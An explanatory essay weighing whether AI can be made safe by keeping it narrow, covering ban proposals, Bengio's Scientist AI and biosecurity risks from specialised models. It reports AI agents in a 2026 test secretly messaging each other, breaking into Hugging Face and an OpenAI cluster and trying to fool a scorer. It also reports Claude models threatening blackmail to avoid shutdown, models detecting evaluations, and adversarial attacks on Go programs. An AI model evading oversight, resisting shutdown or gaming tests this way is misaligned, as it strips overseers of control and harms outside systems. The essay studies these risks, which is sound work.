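# Whether AI can be made safe by keeping it narrow, and the case for regulating general-purpose systems

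## What is a narrow AI model, and what do its advocates propose?

A narrow AI model, such as a chess program, is competent at one task or field and little else. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can handle a wide range of tasks, including many that nobody specifically trained it for. Some researchers and campaigners argue that developers can keep AI safe only by building narrow models and stopping short of powerful general-purpose systems. They add that developers will not stop voluntarily, so governments must make them. Lawmakers in London and Washington have turned parts of this argument into bills.

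### How models are made, and how broad they are

Almost all current AI runs on neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, a program scores how well the network does a task, checks how small changes to the weights affect the score, and shifts the weights in the direction that improves it. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The network gains skills this way without anyone writing them down as instructions. To make a general-purpose model, developers first train a network on a huge and varied body of text, pictures or sound, which gives it broad knowledge. They then refine it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio,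 Clare and colleagues (2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, put the total for the leading models of early 2025 at about 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

A model trained on a single task is not necessarily narrow. Some people call language models narrow because they learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text. But the text records people doing many different things, so a model has to learn many different skills to predict it well. Aguirre therefore distinguishes narrow from general systems by how far their makers can foresee what they will do. A top chess program makes moves that no human could predict, but it only plays chess. The makers of a general-purpose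 model cannot fully predict even the kinds of things it will do. GPT-4's trainers, for instance, found abilities that they had neither planned nor expected.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools, with little human direction. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, is a current example. Developers usually make an agent by surrounding a general-purpose model with software that gives it memory, a web browser and the means to run programs. The software also feeds each result back to the model so that it can choose the next step. The model is distinct from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access.

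Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that matches capable humans across most intellectual work, but authors define the threshold differently. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and another co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, gives a common definition in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), describing AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least at human level. Aguirre's definition of "full" AGI is stricter. Such a system would do nearly all of these tasks unsupervised, at or above the level of the best experts, which no single human can do. No system is generally agreed to be AGI. Aguirre classed OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, as weak AGI and listed no example of full AGI.

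A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans at most intellectual work. Nobody has shown that one exists, though Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in an autumn 2026 post that superintelligence "is arriving" (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

### Three things that people call narrow

Some models are narrow because their developers trained them on one field only. The usual example is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind model that predicts the shapes of proteins, which Aguirre lists as narrow AI. But Bengio and colleagues class a later version, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt a model of protein structure to other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding where small molecules bind to them, or designing new peptides. Both descriptions are reasonable, since AlphaFold is narrow compared with a chatbot but general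 compared with a program that does exactly one calculation. A law that used the wider definition of general-purpose, however, would cover the model that advocates present as the safe alternative.

Other models are general but lack certain abilities. Developers can filter material on a dangerous subject out of the training data so that the model never learns it, or they can remove the knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning.

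The word "narrow" also covers a general-purpose model that a company has told to do one job. A firm that wants a customer-service chatbot will often build it on another company's general model and instruct it to refuse other requests. This practice, called scoping, limits what the chatbot will do but not what the underlying model can do, so anyone who gets past the instruction can use the model's full range of abilities. Safety claims about AlphaFold therefore do not carry over to such a chatbot, although companies might market both as specialised AI.

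Removing one ability from a general model also doesn't make it narrow. A chatbot stripped of virology can still write code, draft contracts and plan a journey. To make it narrow, its developers would have to keep a single field and remove everything else. They can test whether they have removed virology by asking the model virology questions. But to show that a model can do *only* virology, they would have to show that it lacks every other skill, including skills nobody thought to list. Success at removing one dangerous subject is therefore weak evidence that developers can turn a general model into a narrow one.

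### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre draws three properties of AI systems as overlapping circles: autonomy (how far a system acts on its own), generality (how many kinds of task it covers and how readily it takes on new ones), and intelligence (how well it performs them). He thinks the most acute danger comes from systems that have all three to a high degree, and he does not treat generality as dangerous in itself. When he wrote, only humans had the full combination. He thinks this combination makes people much more effective than software, and that it would let a machine replace them outright instead of helping them. He suggests reading "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence".

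The table sets out the regions of the diagram, with examples from the essay and from its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*.

| Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Example | How Aguirre would treat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Low | A bot that bids in auctions | Among the least problematic |
| Low | High | Low | A small language model | Among the least problematic |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Among the least problematic |
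| High | High | Low | A trustworthy personal assistant of limited ability | Ordinary liability |
| High | Low | High | A self-driving car | Existing regulation, no extra liability |
| Low | High | High | An "oracle" that answers questions and takes no action | Ordinary liability |
| High | High | High | Full AGI | Do not build it |

Ordinary liability, the duty to pay for harm, applies when someone can show that the developer was at fault. For systems with all three properties, Aguirre wants strict liability, where the developer pays whether or not it was careless, and in some cases personal criminal liability for those responsible. He hopes this would lead companies to leave out at least one of the properties. To stop superintelligence, he relies on a hard cap on the computation used to train and run any system.

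Three of the rows that Aguirre accepts are general systems. A developer could stay out of the middle by keeping a system narrow, or by limiting its autonomy or ability. Aguirre calls everything outside the middle Tool AI, meaning AI that stays under human direction, and he includes general systems that perform at human level but no higher. He does not call these systems safe. He compares them to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but has no inclination to, unlike a pet tiger. He says that systems with two of the three properties would take major efforts to manage.

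The three ways out are not equally secure. He notes in his essay's table of missing capabilities that developers can turn language models into agents with "wrappers", the surrounding software described above. A passive oracle is therefore one engineering step away from the middle of the diagram, and a customer might take that step. A model limited to protein chemistry is much further away. This is probably the best reason to prefer narrow models to general ones that only answer questions.

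### Who is asking for what

Tegmark defines tool AI as AI "that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals". A general system could in principle qualify, but AGI doesn't for now because nobody knows how to control it. He would keep AGI off the market until its makers could state and justify a failure rate, as jet engine makers must, and he would apply safety standards to development as well as sale. At a 2025 conference summarised in Web Summit's *The 95% AI*, he again asked for binding oversight like that which governments apply to medicines.

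Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses the word "narrow" most literally. His university's profile of him, *Heading off catastrophe*, describes him as an enthusiast for AI in limited systems. In September 2026 he said on the podcast *The Great Simplification* that humanity should not build general superintelligence and could get the economic and scientific benefits from systems that are superhuman in one area, such as curing a specific disease. When the host asked whether people could stop there, he answered that not doing something is easy.

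ControlAI, a British non-profit, has taken the case to legislators. Its *Campaign Statement*, which more than 100 UK parliamentarians support, credits specialised AIs with boosting science, medicine and growth, and warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the group's head, Andrea Miotti, urged governments to act now rather than wait for another warning shot. ControlAI also wrote the bill that Alex Sobel MP has introduced at Westminster, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders's office has published a summary of an American counterpart. The campaign statement contrasts specialised AI with superintelligence and leaves out the many systems in between, including today's chatbots and agents. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft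 Bill* would cover some of these systems, because it would monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence.

Advocates differ over where AI development should stop. All of them object to general systems above some level of power, which is a weaker demand than allowing only narrow models.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, their case runs as follows.

1. Nobody can at present make powerful general-purpose systems safe.
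2. Developers can make narrow systems safe, or at least manageable.
3. Narrow systems can deliver most of the benefit that people want from AI.
4. Developers will not hold back from powerful general systems unless someone makes them.
5. Governments must therefore restrict those systems by law.

If step 1 is false, the case for a ban mostly disappears. Steps 2 and 3 affect how much a ban would sacrifice. If narrow systems turn out to be risky or feeble, a government might still want to restrict general ones, but it would give up much more by doing so. Aguirre expects to lose "surprisingly little" by forgoing AGI. He concedes that cures for some diseases would come later, but argues that humanity can wait for a benefit and cannot undo a catastrophe. Step 5 also depends on the unstated assumption that a law of this kind would work.

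Each step has opponents. Against step 1, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a separate species, and that people can keep control of it without drastic intervention. Step 2 has the problem that a narrow model can still be competent in a dangerous field, such as the design of pathogens. Critics of step 3 can reply that much of the value of current systems comes from their breadth, and that a specialist model may be worse at its own subject than a good generalist. Step 4 fits poorly with current American policy, under which, as TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports, developers voluntarily let intelligence agencies screen their most advanced models before release. Opponents of step 5 doubt that a statute can define the forbidden systems, that inspectors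 could find them, or that rival countries would also hold back.

The critics have different objections. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* takes a similar view to Narayanan and Kapoor, though its writers come from debates over environmental policy and claim no expertise in AI. Discussing the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, they accept that agents disobeyed instructions and covered up cheating. But they see little sign of machines acting on their own volition, and they expect less sweeping measures to be enough. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI makes the technology look inevitable and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm that existing systems already do. That criticism applies to the companies' promises at least as much as to the campaigners' warnings, and someone could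 agree with it and still want strict rules.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote a 2026 paper with Judah Goldfeder and two other colleagues. They call AGI a flawed concept for describing the future of AI and urge the field to embrace specialisation, according to the abstract in New Savanna's *The intelligent AI-based instruments of the future* (2026). LeCun's view of what to build is therefore close to Yampolskiy's, but he has argued that fears of an AI takeover are overblown. TVW quotes him as saying that the biggest danger is capture and centralised control of AI, because AI will come to mediate the information people receive. Other sceptics whom TVW describes worry that rules written with doomsday in mind would favour the largest companies over smaller competitors.

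President Trump objects on strategic grounds, stressing that America must win the AI race against China, and he has signed orders to limit regulation by individual states. Tegmark calls the appeal to China a lobbyist's tactic and says the Chinese government has its own interest in staying in control.

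## Is it generality that makes an AI system dangerous?

Advocates of narrow AI argue that nobody can currently make powerful general-purpose systems safe, and they blame much of the difficulty on breadth. Other researchers share their fears but blame agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. Lawmakers should limit the range of things a model can do if breadth is the problem, but if the problem is agency, a model that knew almost everything could still be safe as long as it had no goals.

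### Why breadth makes control harder

A narrow system can pursue the wrong goal. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) gives the example of an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game. Its developers rewarded it for points, so it went round in circles collecting them instead of finishing the race. The damage stayed inside the game because the agent could not affect anything else.

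Brookings concludes that the failures of narrow systems stay within their own domains. But it also classes GPT-4 and two Claude models as narrow. GPT-4 tricked a human worker into solving a test meant to keep bots out, and the Claude models sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut them down. All three are general-purpose models, and they could lie to or threaten a person because they had learned far more than their assigned task required.

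The argument that breadth makes control harder has four parts.

**A broad system can model its own situation.** A model trained on a large share of everything people have written learns about AI companies, safety tests and the habits of the people who run them. Bengio and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Developers could therefore miss a dangerous ability before release.

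Researchers at LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI design, tested a more basic kind of self-monitoring. They disturbed a model's internal activity at one sentence, either by blanking out part of that activity or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. All the models they tried identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use that kind of blanking during training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could detect that it is being trained. They haven't shown that any model does this in practice.

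**An AI system needs many skills to operate without human supervision.** It would have to find computers to run on, write software, deal with people and recover from mistakes. A model with a single skill would get stuck at the first problem that required another. A person could supply the missing skills, but that would be misuse rather than loss of control.

**Many different goals give a system reason to gain resources and avoid shutdown.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom's example is a superintelligence with the goal of making paper clips. It would take resources from everything else and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't make paper clips when it is off. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. A chess program would also win fewer games if someone switched it off, but it has no concept of being switched off. A system needs breadth to make that connection. This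 argument is about which behaviour would be useful to a system, and it doesn't prove that training will produce systems that behave that way.

**No test can cover an open-ended range of tasks.** Since the makers of a general-purpose model cannot foresee everything it might do, testers try a sample of tasks and hope the model behaves similarly on the rest. Tegmark adds in *The Hopium Wars* that most safety training teaches models not to *say* bad things, which may leave their goals unchanged. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory and other tools. Testing the language model alone would reveal little about the whole system.

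The problem with testing applies to every broad system, even one that only answers questions, while the argument about resources and shutdown applies only to systems that pursue goals. Breadth therefore makes a goal-directed system harder to contain, but these arguments don't show that breadth produces goals.

### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

Most advocates treat control as an unsolved problem. Tegmark would allow AGI onto the market if a company solved it, and Aguirre accepts that humanity might one day choose to build more powerful systems, once it has the science and the institutions. Yampolskiy thinks no solution exists. In The Great Simplification's *Don't Build Gods*, he compares controlling a superintelligence indefinitely to building a perpetual motion machine. He therefore wants a permanent ban rather than a pause. He puts the odds of human extinction from AI above 99%, but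 he means that control is impossible and doesn't intend the number as a calibrated forecast.

He argues from limits on what people can predict, explain and verify. Anyone who could foresee every decision of a smarter system would have to be as smart as the system. A complete explanation of its reasoning would be too complicated for people to follow, and a simplified one would leave things out. No one can certify in advance a system that keeps learning and changing. Locking the system in an isolated computer only delays the danger, in his view, because people have to take information out of it to use it, and that information can influence them.

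The word "indefinitely" makes the claim easier to defend but less informative. Suppose a control method has a 1% chance of failing each year. The chance that it lasts a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and the chance that it lasts 500 years is below 1%. Failure eventually becomes nearly certain unless the yearly risk keeps shrinking fast enough. Yampolskiy could be right about this, and a government would still learn very little from it about the next ten years.

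Yampolskiy's premise about prediction is too weak to support his conclusion. People can sometimes know the limits of a system's behaviour without foreseeing the details, as they do with the chess program whose moves nobody can predict. But that program's behaviour is limited because the program is narrow, so Yampolskiy's critics would need to find some other limit for a general system.

A writer in Persuasion, replying to an article by ControlAI's Miotti, disputes the premise about explanation. He points out that users can now read a chatbot's reasoning as it works, and argues that this makes computers easier to interpret than ever. Such reasoning is useful evidence, but it may not match what determines the model's output. Engineers can design a particular program so that they can verify it, even though nobody can verify every possible program. They have not yet managed this for a large neural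 network.

Together, Yampolskiy's premises make a perfect and permanent guarantee very unlikely, but they don't rule out control that is good enough for a long time.

### Blaming agency, and the Scientist AI proposal

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and is LawZero's scientific director, thinks the main danger comes from agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which he wrote with twelve colleagues, proposes an alternative called "Scientist AI", a broad system that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but have no goals. LawZero divides agency into the means to act, goal-directedness and intelligence. It wants to limit the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible. Breadth is not one of the three parts, and the Scientist AI would take questions on any subject.

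Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They trace unwanted goals to the two usual stages of training. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers that people approve of, which favours answers that influence people over true ones.

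The Scientist AI would learn differently, from training data that its developers had first relabeled. If a newspaper states that a drug works, the data would record that the newspaper said so on a certain date, leaving open whether the drug works. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would count as facts. The system, called the Predictor, would then learn to explain why people made the statements they did, and one possible explanation is always that the statement is true.

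For a question y in a context x, the Predictor would estimate P(y | x, D), the probability that a perfect reasoner would assign to y after seeing the data D. It could answer immediately, or first write out possible explanations, judge how likely each is, and average over them.

The most important rule is that training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Otherwise it could improve its score by making its forecasts come true. The authors call this consequence invariance. The Predictor could still forecast the effects of its answers, but training would not reward it for causing them.

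The authors offer a mathematical bound in support:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors found among those with similar training scores, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. For illustration, if R were one in a million and C were 10, the probability would be at most one in 100,000. The authors argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and that C is small because training never rewards those errors. But almost all random neural networks are harmless because they are useless, so the bound is reassuring only if dangerous systems are also rare among very capable ones. Only experiments on real systems can show whether they are.

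The Predictor would also check agents' actions. Before an agent acted, separate software would use the Predictor to estimate how likely the action was to cause certain harms, and would block the action if the added risk passed a set threshold. This arrangement is appealing because the checker would have no interest of its own in the outcome.

So far LawZero has published theory and some experiments, including the one on disturbed sentences, which used existing language models. The 2026 paper specifies what relabelling the data must achieve but gives no finished method for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the safety case rests on assumptions and mentions proposed experiments to test them.

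One objection is that the Scientist AI is an oracle, and anyone could turn it into an agent with a software wrapper. The wrapper would query the model for the action most likely to achieve some result, carry it out, and repeat. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this, and their argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. LawZero is itself working on agentic versions. It says the agency would sit in separate code that people can inspect, and the Predictor would block harmful actions. That helps only if the operator keeps the safeguard, and someone who copied the model could remove it.

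Forecasts that affect what they predict pose another difficulty. Suppose a forecast of a bank run would cause one, while a forecast of calm would keep depositors calm. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't be the basis for choosing which to publish. Bengio and colleagues would have the surrounding code choose according to explicit safety criteria. This is reasonable, but part of the system would then be choosing between outcomes.

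Given these objections, breadth matters more than Bengio's diagnosis implies. The Scientist AI could answer questions on any subject, so a wrapper would make it a general agent. A developer who builds a broad model without goals therefore leaves out the dangerous property that other people can most easily add.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must use a specified software weakness to obtain a hidden string of text, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of them. Many of the tasks were probably impossible to solve in the prescribed way.

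OpenAI invited two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate how its agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

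The agents seem to have been trying to pass the test. OpenAI says a primary driver was the search for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues put more weight on attempts to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a shortcut to the flags early on, but they inferred from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method. They hoped that data held by Hugging Face would help them fool it. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

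This fits part of the theory about goals and resources. The agents gathered credentials, access and allies because these were useful for an ordinary task. But some agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. These agents did not put their own survival first, which is still consistent with the theory because it treats survival only as a means to other goals.

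The incident is more direct evidence for blaming agency than for blaming breadth. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks that appeared impossible. Both findings match Bengio's warning about rewarding systems for results. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. This change in setup did not make the model any narrower.

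Breadth mattered as well. The task was confined to one field, but the agents read a research paper, reasoned about how someone would grade them, divided up the work and persuaded one another to help. An agent that could only analyse software would have struggled with most of that. The agents were autonomous, general and highly capable, the combination Aguirre warns about. However, OpenAI did not run the test with a specialist hacking agent or with a broad system that lacked goals, so nobody can say how much each property contributed.

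The incident also cannot show how often agents would behave like this in normal use, because OpenAI had switched off several of its usual safeguards. Its agreement with the investigators did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out. Their difficulty is a good argument for the kind of disinterested checker that Bengio wants to build.

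### Doubts that loss of control is near

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. A sceptic could call it a security failure. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but nobody had applied such monitoring to these tests. On this reading, companies need better security and closer supervision, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of any other technology.

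Brookings argued in July 2025 that the danger was remote. It cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and it saw signs that progress was slowing. The second point is now out of date. By February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* had recorded continued gains in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, and the agents of July 2026 found previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. These developments do less to undermine the survey, since systems can become dangerous without being generally intelligent in the researchers' sense. Brookings also accepts that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until someone makes progress on aligning them with human aims, so it disagrees with the campaigners mostly about timing.

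A deeper disagreement is about where an AI system's goals come from. Brookings says that AI systems do nothing unless people tell them to, and the article in Persuasion rejects the idea that they will develop goals of their own. At Hugging Face, people gave the agents the goal of passing a test, but the agents chose their own methods. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. Tegmark's comparison to a heat-seeking missile fits this case, because someone running from one doesn't care whether it has goals in any human sense.

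The Persuasion writer also argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than height, so it makes little sense to talk of machines surpassing human intelligence. This is a fair criticism of loose talk about superintelligence, but the control argument depends only on machines outperforming people at particular things, such as finding flaws in software. He adds that self-improvement cannot continue without limit, because almost every real process eventually stops improving. That is probably true, but self-improvement could still take machines well above human ability before it stops.

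The strongest evidence on the sceptics' side is that people regained control of these agents after losing it for days, which is far from the permanent loss that campaigners fear. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Others later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, but OpenAI detected them on 19 July and began shutting down the runs.

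## Are narrow models safe?

The case for narrow AI assumes that developers can make narrow systems safe, or at least manageable. Whether they can depends on the danger, since a system can be safe in one respect and dangerous in another. People could lose control of a system, so that it acts against their wishes and they cannot stop it. Someone could misuse a system to hurt others. A system could also fail at its task, as when a program that reads X-rays misses a tumour.

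### Loss of control

AlphaFold cannot make plans about computers, companies or the people who might switch it off, because its training data describe proteins and leave these out. A chess program is slightly more worrying because it pursues a goal. But it can only make chess moves, and its training rewarded it only for what happened on the board.

Bengio and colleagues list abilities that could let a system permanently escape human control. These include carrying out long plans, deceiving and persuading people, inferring what people believe, knowing about its own situation, evading oversight and copying itself to other machines. The system would also need a tendency to use these abilities against people, and someone would have to deploy it where it had the opportunity. A protein model has none of these abilities, so its tendencies and where it is deployed hardly matter for this risk.

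This reasoning holds up well for chess programs, which overtook the best human players years ago and have kept getting stronger only at chess. But stronger narrow models can acquire abilities that nobody trained them for. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, learned to recognise features such as the boundaries between the coding and non-coding parts of genes. It could also predict the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, without training specific to that task. It is unclear whether Evo 2 passes Aguirre's test of narrowness, which is whether a system's makers can foresee what it will do. Still, all of these abilities were in biology, as one would expect from a model trained only on DNA.

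The reasoning fails when the field involves people or computers. Suppose a company trained a model only to break into computer networks. Most definitions would class it as narrow, but to improve, it would have to learn how administrators detect intruders and how to keep its access after they respond, which is close to evading oversight. A model trained only to persuade would have to learn what people believe. A model that did nothing but AI research might build a general system. The safety of a narrow model therefore depends heavily on its subject, and a law that only counted how many tasks a model could do would not account for this.

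Narrow agents can still learn the wrong goal, as the boat-racing agent did. An agent with a similar fault could do serious damage if someone put it in charge of a power grid. But it would have no information about its operators or its off switch that it could use to resist being shut down, so the failure wouldn't lead to a lasting loss of control.

### Misuse of biological and chemical models

A narrow model's lack of goals and planning doesn't prevent misuse, because the person misusing it supplies both. The danger depends on whether the model's one subject can be used to hurt people.

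In the best-known early case, from 2022, researchers at the drug company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used their drug-discovery software to search for poisons instead of medicines while preparing a talk for an arms-control conference in Switzerland. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the software proposed 40,000 highly toxic molecules within hours, including a nerve agent. Nobody made any of them, so the toxicity of the new molecules was only a prediction. The researchers said they had never thought about the possibility of misuse before. The software was easy to repurpose because a model that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules must be able to recognise them. Confining the model more strictly to drug discovery would not have removed that ability.

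A later case concerned proteins. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to check whether an order resembles the genes for known toxins or viruses. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open-source design software could produce versions of harmful proteins that the screening would miss. The team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones.

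The researchers worked on the problem discreetly for ten months and distributed a patch to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. A preprint from the project, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the patches. That figure covers only the designs that computer measures rated as more likely to keep their original function. It also averages results from several screening tools, so some orders may get a weaker check than others.

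The study took place entirely on computers, and nobody knows whether the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience, who co-wrote the study, said at a briefing that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. But better design software could attract people who would not have tried before.

In a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested four patched tools on partial sequences of the redesigned genes. Two performed well without further changes, and the other two improved after upgrades. The researchers also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current design software may be unable to disguise a protein enough to pass updated screening while keeping it functional. But they expect screening that relies on resemblance to known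 threats to become less effective as design software improves. They want tools that predict what a protein would do, but none is ready for use.

In this case the protection came from the companies that make DNA. Developers can also try to build protection into the model, and Evo 2 is a test of that approach. Its makers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life and published the model for anyone to use. To limit misuse, they left some viruses out of the training data, much as language model developers filter out dangerous subjects. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings, 2026) reports that the makers excluded viruses that can infect human cells, and that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses. NVIDIA describes a wider exclusion of all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals,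 plants and fungi.

The exclusion worked as intended in the released model. However, *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* reports that further training could partly restore the missing abilities. The test measured the model's predictions about viruses, so it doesn't show that anyone could use the altered model to make one. Still, the result means that leaving out data is a weaker safeguard when a developer publishes the model's weights, because other people can put the data back. Trump and his co-authors say regulators would need to judge what a model might do with more data as well as what it can do when tested.

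Most specialised biological tools have no such protection. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 tools in which only 3% had any safeguard. They also cite a study that rated 23% of the best-performing tools as having high potential for misuse. Of those, 61.5% were fully open source, or about one in seven of the best-performing tools. Some developers do restrict access, as Google DeepMind does with its protein-design model AlphaProteo. But safeguards for specialised tools tend to lag behind those for general-purpose models, which weakens the case for specialised tools as the safe alternative.

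Advocates of narrow AI can reasonably reply that a design tool can suggest a molecule or a protein, but the user still has to obtain materials, carry out the laboratory work and find out why it failed. Many AI-generated designs don't work, and testing them takes skill. General-purpose models can help with these steps. In one study described by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. General-purpose agents can also now operate specialised tools for people who lack the training to use them.

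Restricting general systems could therefore take away help that a novice would need, while leaving a trained biologist with the same design tools. How much the restriction would help depends largely on whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or brings weapons within the reach of beginners, and experts disagree about this.

### Failure, and the Go programs that lost

A specialist program can be far better than any human at its task and still fail badly in unusual situations. The clearest evidence comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory.

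In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The adversaries won more than 97% of their games while KataGo was running at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into positions where it made serious blunders, rather than by playing Go well.

The same attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without being retrained. It was simple enough for human experts to learn, and they could then consistently beat superhuman programs without help from a computer. The researchers trained KataGo against the attack, but the underlying weakness remained.

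A later paper, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tried more thoroughly to repair the weakness. The researchers chose Go because it ought to be a favourable case. Go programs are far better than people on average, which leaves plenty of room for caution, and every game already pits them against an opponent trying to beat them. The researchers tested three defences, including switching to a different type of neural network. A defended program could resist the original attack, but when the researchers trained the adversary further, it won again with a slight variation on its old strategy. The extra training took only 8% of the computation used for the defence.

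If each repair costs about twelve times as much as the attack that defeats it, a developer could keep spending and still be vulnerable to an opponent with a much smaller budget.

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the problem. Suppose a program wins 3,000 randomly chosen games in a row. If its true chance of losing such a game is p, the probability of winning all 3,000 is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.001. The tester can therefore be fairly confident that the program loses no more than about one such game in 1,000. But an adversary looks for games unlike the ones tested, and the program may lose nearly all of those.

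The Go results matter most where someone has a reason to attack a system. Criminals will search for gaps in a fraud-detection program, and enemy forces will do the same with a military one. Nobody gains much by tricking a protein model into predicting the wrong shape. Narrow systems can also fail without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues give the example of image-recognition software that makes mistakes when the lighting or background changes, and list this among the problems that affect all kinds of AI systems.

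A narrow system usually does less damage when it fails. When KataGo blunders, it only loses a game of Go. A biologist can test a protein design in the laboratory and throw it away if it doesn't work. However, the damage depends on what people use the system for and whether they check its output before acting on it. A self-driving car is also a narrow system, but its mistakes can kill people before anyone can intervene.

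### Are narrow systems easier to verify?

Testing can show that a system worked on the cases that someone tried. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that it will work on every case within stated limits. To obtain one, a developer needs an exact description of the system, a definition of the inputs it may receive, and a precise rule that its outputs must satisfy, called a specification. If f is the system, X the set of permitted inputs and S the specification, the developer must prove that

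for every x in X, the output f(x) satisfies S.

The developer of a neural network already has the exact description, because the network's weights are numbers. The other parts are harder, but a bounded task makes them easier. The permitted inputs to a chess program are the legal positions, and a programmer can write out the rule that every move must be legal. A chatbot's users can type anything, and nobody has written a precise rule that separates harmful answers from harmless ones in every situation.

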